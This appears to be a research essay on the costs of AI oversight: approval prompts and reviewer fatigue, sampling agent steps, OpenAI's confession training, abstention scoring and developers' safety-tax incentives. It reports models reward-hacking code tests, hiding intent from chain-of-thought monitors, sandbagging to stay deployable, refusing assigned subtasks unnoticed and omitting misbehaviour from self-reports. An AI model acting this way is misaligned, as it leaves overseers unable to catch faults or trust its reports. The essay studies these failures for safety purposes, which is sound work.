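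Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides a rough estimate of how much approval prompts reduce output overall. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. Among business customers that adopted it, people using auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) than people who weren't. If the approval prompts were the only difference, they would have reduced the other users' output by about a fifth. But heavy users may be more likely to choose auto mode, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

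### How many agents one person can review

A reviewer can check one agent's work while others are running. Suppose that reading a request takes r = 2 of the 10 minutes, and the other 8 pass before the reviewer gets to it. A person who reviews without a break can approve 30 requests an hour. Each approval allows another 5 minutes of work, so an hour of reviewing supports 150 minutes of agent work. In general, one reviewer can support the equivalent of

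a / r = 5 / 2 = 2.5

agents working continuously. Seven or eight agents that are each active a third of the time reach this limit, and adding more only makes the queue longer. Keeping 100 agents continuously active would take 40 people who did nothing but review. If each request took nine minutes to judge, about as long as Khan and colleagues' judges needed for a debate, one reviewer could not keep even one agent busy.

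Software teams describe the same limit. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports the same shift across the industry. One customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four agent sessions open at once. He can do this because auto mode handles the approvals, but he still checks work that affects other teams himself.

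Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved. If human time is the limit, partial automation raises output only modestly. For example, if every code change used to take the same amount of human time and 12% of changes now need none, the same staff could handle about 14% more changes.

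### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may still be reviewing carefully, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually catch none of the dangerous ones. Nobody can tell the two reviewers apart without knowing which requests were dangerous.

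Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may only reflect a difference in taste, but the rate suggests that people consider plans more carefully than individual commands. Approving plans also means the agent spends less of its time waiting. An agent that waits 10 minutes for approval of a plan and then works for an hour is active 86% of the time. Approving plans rather than commands fits the advice of Farquhar and colleagues to use the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

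In June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. jc-aiwiki puts its use at about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and more than 40% among those with at least 750.

But experienced users may still be supervising. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. This removes the waiting, because the agent keeps working while the person watches. But the person still has to pay attention, and may step in only after harm has occurred.

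### What human checks catch

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these requests (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate by just over half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

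The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic was testing a product it sells, and the testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own files. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. Data from real use are consistent with the experiment, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and a model judged how serious the harm was.

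Independent research has found similar problems. In an experiment reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't know what the script will do without opening it.

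In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their own habits. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore poor evidence of careful approval. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

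There are few good measurements of how long people take to review agents' code or how many bugs they find. Wu and colleagues cite an older study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing code, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster than those written only by people, and received fewer comments and reviews. Reviewers may have been less thorough, or the code may have needed less discussion.

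Self-reports are also a poor guide to how long work takes. Most developers in the survey said agents reduced their workload, but Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up but had taken 19% longer.

Sending reviewers fewer requests might make them more careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. An automatic filter decided which of 125 actions, about two thirds of them dangerous, to send to the reviewer. When the decline began after 50 reviews, sending every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% through.

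This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and Turan had no data from real reviewers. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that attention declines, but its testers began by catching about 17% of dangerous commands rather than 100%. Sending them fewer requests would have avoided the later decline, but they would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

### Checking a random sample

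In amplification, the overseer demonstrates how to break up a limited sample of questions, and a model learns to break up the rest. A developer could supervise a working agent in a similar way by having a person check a random fraction of its steps in depth.

Let q be the fraction of steps the person checks, d the chance that they notice a fault in a step they check, and k the number of faulty steps. The person catches any given fault with probability qd and misses it with probability 1 − qd. If these chances are independent, the probability of missing every fault is (1 − qd)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

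1 − (1 − qd)^k.

With q = 0.05, d = 0.8 and k = 20, the person reads 5% of the steps and has a chance of 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, of discovering that something is wrong.

| Steps checked | Chance of noticing a fault in a checked step | Faulty steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20 | 56% |
| 17% | 80% | 20 | 95% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 20 | 95% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 20 | 13% |
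| 5% | 80% | 1 | 4% |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 80% |

A reviewer who checks 17% of steps and notices 80% of the faults in them catches as many faults as one who checks every step but is only as attentive as Anthropic's testers. If each check took the same time, sampling would take 83% less time overall. Careful checks take longer, but the reviewer could spend almost six times as long on each one before sampling took as long as checking every step. Sampling alone won't make people this attentive, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Reviewers also need enough time and information to understand each step they check.

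Sampling also removes most of the waiting. If the agent in the earlier example stopped for 10 minutes after only one in 20 of its 5-minute stretches, it would wait an average of half a minute per stretch and be active 91% of the time. With two minutes of reading per check, one reviewer could support the equivalent of 50 continuously active agents instead of 2.5. If each check took 10 minutes of careful reading, the reviewer could support 10. The agents wouldn't have to wait at all if the reviewer checked their work afterwards.

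A person who checks 5% of steps will find 0.8 of the 20 faults on average, so a discovery is mainly useful as a warning to stop the agent and review the rest of its work. The checks have to be unpredictable, or an agent could behave well only when it expected one. Faults that share a cause may also be equally hard to notice, in which case the formula overstates the chance of catching one.

Checking a sample of steps after they run fails when a single step can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A reviewer who checks 5% of steps and detects 80% of the faults in them has a 4% chance of catching a single faulty step, and would catch it too late to prevent the harm. A person has to check such a step before it happens, and even then a reviewer with the same detection rate will miss one fault in five.

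Checking every irreversible step in advance and sampling the rest would therefore take less work. If 10 of 1,000 steps are irreversible, a person would review those 10 and about 50 of the others, or about 60 in all. In its advice on auto mode, Anthropic similarly recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Requiring human approval for dangerous steps depends on knowing which steps are dangerous, and that is often a matter of judgment. Turan had a language model label 125 actions from the viewpoints of three different reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe from the pragmatic reviewer's viewpoint and 45 from the cautious reviewer's.

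Developers can avoid some of these judgments by making more actions reversible or by isolating the agent in a sandbox, where it can't reach anything important. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Most of this work happens before the agent starts, so it doesn't add to the waiting.

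## Rewarding honesty

People who supervise working agents miss many faults, and careful checking takes hours they may not have. It would help if models reported their own faults. A debater earns its reward by exposing the other side's errors, so debate gives it no direct reason to volunteer its own. OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for honest reports about its own work. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it only 4.4% of the time. The reports take some extra computation, but developers can choose when to request them.

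Admitting ignorance appears to reduce performance more, because a model that answers "I don't know" scores lower on most benchmarks than one that guesses. Much of this loss comes from how the benchmarks are scored. Training a model to decline questions can also do real harm, because some models learn to decline far too often, but a 2026 method largely avoided this.

### A report with its own reward

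OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second piece of text, which OpenAI calls a confession. It contains:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed;
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each of them;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

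During training, the answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. The confession's score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps whatever it earned by cheating and also earns the confession reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

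Without this separation, training can discourage honesty by accident. If a model ends a failed solution by admitting that it failed, and a single reward covers the whole text, training makes the admission less likely along with the rest. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that the training signal worked against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of responses. When they shielded the admissions from this signal in a small pilot, the models admitted failure 19 percentage points more often on average.

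### Why a model might tell the truth

A model can fool the judge of its confessions as well as the judge of its answers, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will still usually be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming test honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns the higher expected reward for the answer. In the confession, the model could deny cheating and hope the judge believes it, or show exactly how it cheated. The judge can easily check the admission because it only has to look at the code the model points to.

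Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

v > d.

The judge doesn't have to be reliable for honesty to be the better strategy. If it accepts half of all false denials, it only needs to accept more than half of true admissions.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even when the number was wrong, and the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The confessions became more accurate, although the same weak model judged them. By the end of training, the model confessed in nearly every case where it had not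 complied.

The judge doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model followed its instructions. A developer who knew that could penalise the violation directly. Barak and colleagues therefore want to add confessions to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tasks, so that models don't learn to be candid only in obvious safety tests. Prover-verifier training, by contrast, needs problems with known answers.

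### How honest the reports are

The 4.4% figure is an average over tests designed to make the model misbehave. OpenAI defines these false negatives as cases in which the model doesn't comply and then doesn't confess, which suggests that the figure is a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If so, how reassuring it is depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

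OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because it already rarely accused itself falsely. But it made the model much more likely to admit actual misbehaviour and say which objective it had violated, where previously it had often said it was unsure.

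Confessions seemed to get worse on one test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had been told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did this to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline.

The researchers also gave a monitor confessions in place of the chain of thought, or alongside it, and measured the results with the g-mean² score. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes improved the score. Many of these tests were not ideal for confessions because they checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, and a model can use a hint without breaking any instruction. Confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so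 they could still be useful if reasoning became unreadable.

These results all come from OpenAI. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows why a developer shouldn't take a model's account of itself at face value if the model hasn't had this kind of training. It found almost no correlation (0.04) between how models said they would behave in a described situation and how they did behave. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Confessing is easier than predicting, because the model can look back at what it has just written.

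Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models trained on the output of teacher models with implanted quirks. A control model, whose teacher had no implanted quirk, still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that mostly followed from the question.

### What the reports cost

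Like a translation of a model's reasoning, a confession adds computation and delay only when somebody requests it. If, hypothetically, a model uses 5,000 tokens to reason and answer and another 500 to confess, the confession adds 10% to the text the model generates. A task with many instructions would need a longer confession.

Training costs more because the model has to write the extra reports and a judge has to score them. OpenAI's first experiment used relatively little computation and data. If OpenAI adds confessions to all its reinforcement learning, as Barak and colleagues propose, this extra cost will grow with the rest of training.

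The effect on the main answers is less certain. Because the rewards are separate, the model never has to give up reward for its answer to earn reward for its confession. But one network learns both tasks, so training on one could still affect the other. OpenAI compared the model with a control that had the same training without confessions, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures for the main task. Any loss in performance may well be close to zero, but separating the rewards doesn't prove that.

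Confessions also don't prevent bad behaviour. In the experiment with the weak judge, the model kept gaming the word counts while its confessions improved. A developer who wants better answers has to act on the confessions, for example by discarding an answer and generating another. If 10% of answers came with a credible admission and the developer replaced each one once, the replacements would add roughly another 10% to the computation.

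### Leaving honesty to chance

A developer could skip the honesty reward and hope that an honest model stays honest. Feng and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. They first taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit when its attempt had failed, then used reinforcement learning to reward it only for solving the puzzle.

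They repeated the training 20 times. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The average admission rate was 63%, slightly below the 68% before reinforcement learning, and half of the runs ended above that starting level. Rewarding results therefore left the model's honesty largely to chance and didn't consistently reduce it. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%.

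The same researchers trained the model to use a polite phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, the model followed the rule perfectly by the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. This suggests that a clear incentive to report failures would make reporting more consistent too.

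Feng and colleagues tried a less demanding measure than a separate report. They penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but only on correctly formatted failed attempts. Admissions became much more consistent. As a result, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more.

### Why guessing pays

Admitting ignorance is a different kind of honesty, and ordinary benchmarks score it no higher than a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing is never worse than leaving the question blank, however unsure the student is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers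 as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and c the penalty if it is wrong. The expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p).

Declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p > c / (1 + c). To make that threshold equal to a chosen confidence t, set

c = t / (1 − t).

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guess at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the student should leave the question blank. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions.

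Suppose two models know the same things, but Model A says when it is unsure and Model B always guesses. If both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and B guesses the other 40 with a 30% success rate, B gets 12 more right than A but also gets 28 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
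| Model B | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 |

A's honesty appears to lower its score by 12 points, but A has as much knowledge as B and could guess equally well if asked.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark of factual knowledge with a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This corresponds to t = 0.5. The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

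wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum reasoning effort in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The two models differ in knowledge and training, so the gap doesn't measure what it would cost OpenAI to make Astra guess less.

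Two OpenAI models show that a developer can reduce guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 92% of the questions it didn't get right. The rate fell to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra's accuracy on that version of the test was 63%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to about 19%. This doesn't isolate the cost of honesty either, because the newer model improved in many other ways and might have gained more accuracy if it had kept guessing.

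Changing the size of the penalty can reverse a ranking. In the following table, the share of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its net score, so rounding makes the last column approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 58 | 54 | 22 |
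| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 30 |

When Fable doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining about 57% of the time. That is nearly the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but Fable answers so many questions correctly that it is wrong on only 12% of all questions. It scores higher than Argon until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 3 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 76%. Somebody who can easily check answers would probably prefer Fable, while somebody who has to act on them unchecked might prefer Argon. Fable might also decline more questions, and lose fewer points, if it were told that the penalty was 9.

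### Losing ability or only losing marks

To find out whether honesty training has reduced a model's ability, a developer can tell the model to answer every question and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness. If they do equally well, the training has removed guesses but no knowledge. If the honest model does worse, the training has reduced its ability. Users also lose useful answers if a model declines questions that it could have answered with confidence.

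Training with a fixed penalty can cause the second kind of loss. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward based only on right and wrong answers quickly drove "I don't know" responses nearly to zero, because declining earned no more than a wrong answer. Rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer but less than a right one preserved some of these responses. But *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can also make models decline more and more often while their accuracy falls. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from them. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

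The same reward can affect models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", one model declined every question. The other declined 41% of them, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell by up to 19 percentage points, to about 49%. The method failed on open-ended questions, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at first for training to reinforce it.

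Training a model to adjust to the user's threshold avoids the need for a single compromise. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target t in each prompt and trained one model to follow it. An earlier attempt had failed, and they traced much of the problem to the advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the answers to a question are right and half are wrong, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so the model could hardly learn to treat the two penalties differently.

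He and colleagues removed the division. They gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating. By the end of training, a right answer at t = 0.9 earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. The ratio is still 9 to 1, so the threshold doesn't change.

In a test of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, raising the confidence target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the higher target led to about 14 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The model was still overconfident at the higher target, where it should have been right at least 90% of the time when it answered.

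This loss is mostly reversible, because a user who wants more answers can set a lower target. He and colleagues report that the method largely preserved general capabilities compared with ordinary training for correct answers, both in this model and in one with 30 billion parameters. This suggests that the lasting loss can be small, at least on questions with known answers.

### Faults nobody can verify

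Penalising wrong answers requires somebody to know which answers are wrong. If nobody does, a judge can only penalise the answers it disbelieves, so the model learns to answer when the judge is likely to believe it and to decline otherwise. That is useful only if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

The judge can assess a confession without an answer key, but it can check an admission much more easily than a denial. Suppose a model audits a company's accounts and skips a ledger. If it admits this, the judge can look for the missing work. If it reports no problems with its audit, the judge may have to repeat the audit to find out. The model could also confess to a trivial formatting mistake without mentioning the ledger, and the judge would confirm that the mistake was real. As models get better at predicting which lies the judge will accept, d could rise above v for faults like the skipped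 ledger, and the reward would then favour concealment.

Motives are even harder to verify. In the sandbagging test, a judge could confirm that the answers were wrong, but the model's reason for giving them might have left no trace. A reward for honesty also can't reveal a mistake that the model doesn't know it has made. Barak and colleagues warn that, because the report follows a fixed structure, a model might answer every question truthfully and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A developer could audit a random sample of reports in depth and penalise false denials, but only of faults the auditors can find.

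## Whether competing developers would pay

A developer that restores an oversight property bears the whole cost, while its customers, the public and even its rivals may share the benefit. The developer profits only if the property earns or saves it more money than it costs, so it can refuse to pay for a restoration that the industry as a whole could easily afford.

Developers' conduct in 2026 only partly fits this reasoning. Anthropic accepted safeguards that moved some paying customers to a weaker model. But Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded reasoning text during training, a mistake that a few weeks of work might have prevented.

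### Losing customers to a rival

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He assumed several companies have about equally capable pretrained models. If one company's safety training makes its model worse at a task, or more expensive to run, customers who care about that task can move to a rival that skipped the training. Businesses that call a model from their own software can switch especially easily.

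Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted the competitors, though the products also differed in other ways. Even a company without rivals has two reasons to avoid the tax: customers will pay less for a less capable model, and every day of delay loses sales.

Prices in 2026 suggest that some customers accept much larger differences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus. By November, the price had fallen to $8 and $40, and customers could pay double for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But these customers pay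 more for a better or faster model, while Leike's would pay 10% more for the same performance.

Leike made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. Suppose the computation for the research each new model needs costs 1% as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000% raises that to 11%, which a developer might accept. Leike thought that even a 100-fold tax could be acceptable in some cases. With the same starting figure, the research would cost about as much as developing the model, so a tax that high makes sense only if the research is a much smaller share of the budget or is needed only once. A critic that triples the number of model calls would be well within Leike's range, but the 194 calls per question in Khan and colleagues' debates would exceed it.

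Another risk is that performance taxes will compound if each generation of models helps to align the next and has a much higher tax than the last. Delay still matters, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind, and Leike expected that to be very hard to coordinate.

### When paying makes commercial sense

Let R be a developer's revenue, t the tax, and k the percentage of revenue it loses for each 1% of tax. If G is the developer's private gain from the oversight property, paying makes commercial sense when

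G > k × t × R.

A developer that restores oversight can gain customers' trust, face fewer legal claims and debug faster. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe how readable reasoning helped OpenAI with debugging in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During one training run, a reasoning model learned two ways to avoid the tests on its code. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. While training continued, staff could then fix the bugs that allowed the cheating.

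Poor reporting can waste a developer's time. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

In an invented example, a developer has $1 billion in annual revenue and a system property carries a 10% tax. If only that developer pays, customers can switch to a rival, and each 1% of tax reduces its revenue by 2%. If all developers pay, customers' only alternative is to use AI less, and each 1% of tax reduces the developer's revenue by 0.5%.

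| | Developer pays alone | All developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $200 million | $50 million |
| Gain from faster debugging | $40 million | $40 million |
| Gain from fewer legal claims | $30 million | $30 million |
| Gain from customers won from rivals | $50 million | $0 |
| Overall result | −$80 million | +$20 million |

When every developer pays the tax, the developer no longer wins customers by offering something its rivals lack, but in this example it still benefits because it loses far fewer customers. If the size of the tax doesn't affect these gains, the highest tax worth paying rises from 6% to 14%.

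The rule overstates the loss by treating revenue as profit, since a developer spends less when it serves fewer customers. It also leaves out the effects on anyone else. Much of the $200 million would go to rivals rather than disappear, and the property might prevent harm to people who aren't customers. Society could therefore gain from a property that the developer has good commercial reasons to reject.

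### When the aim is to be first

Developers may take greater risks if they expect whichever company first builds a very powerful AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

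A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

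s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which gives a risk of 80%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. At μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
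|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, when capabilities are public, a team in a close second place can threaten to overtake the leader by cutting its precautions, so the leader cuts its own. Public benchmark scores could therefore make a race more dangerous. The model varies only what teams know about capability, so it gives no reason to withhold safety results.

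If oversight takes fewer resources, a team gains less by skipping it, which has the same effect as increasing μ. If dropping all precautions gave half as much advantage, μ would in effect double from 2 to 4. For two teams with e = 1 and public capabilities, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

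In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. In the race model, precautions always make a team less likely to finish first. But a monitor that helps staff find bugs during training could make a team both safer and faster.

### A tax that changes over time

The race model and the decision rule treat the tax as fixed. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets it vary with a technology's capability, and measures it as spending on safety relative to spending on capability. Engineers can solve some safety problems once and then apply the solution cheaply, as with fire-resistant building materials. Other problems, such as computer security, keep changing as the technology advances.

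Cotton-Barratt expects coordination to depend most on how high the tax peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains in the long run. Developers could coordinate relatively easily if the tax never exceeded 0.1%, but a tax that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. The long-run level matters because competition has more time to take effect.

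The burden of maintaining oversight grows faster for some properties than for others. Rewarding a model for staying in one language should remain a small burden as models improve, but waiting for human approval holds up more work as agents get faster, and verifiers may have to improve along with the models they check.

A developer can lower the average safety tax by applying expensive measures only where they matter most. The EA Forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total. Leike thought a 10% tax might be prohibitive, but applying the same measures to one action in 10,000 would add only about 1%. A developer could also charge customers extra for the more reliable agent and let them decide when to use it.

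This works only if the developer can identify the critical actions. The post suggests designing work so that few agents can take them, just as companies give few employees direct access to their bank accounts.

### Keeping graders away from reasoning text

One oversight measure that requires little from developers is to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI aims to do this. Baker and colleagues showed why in an experiment that rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of. The model first became more capable without cheating more, but with further training it continued to cheat and stopped revealing its intentions. A developer that avoids this pressure gives up the early improvement, which is one form of the monitorability tax.

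OpenAI aims only to avoid "strong" pressure, and that wording leaves it some freedom. OpenAI also promised to report monitorability in the system cards for future frontier reasoning models, but only while monitoring reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has added full results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders see reasoning text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, smaller incident also affected Opus 4.6. According to Webull, Anthropic put the share at 2.7% or more for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to reduce it below 0.1%.

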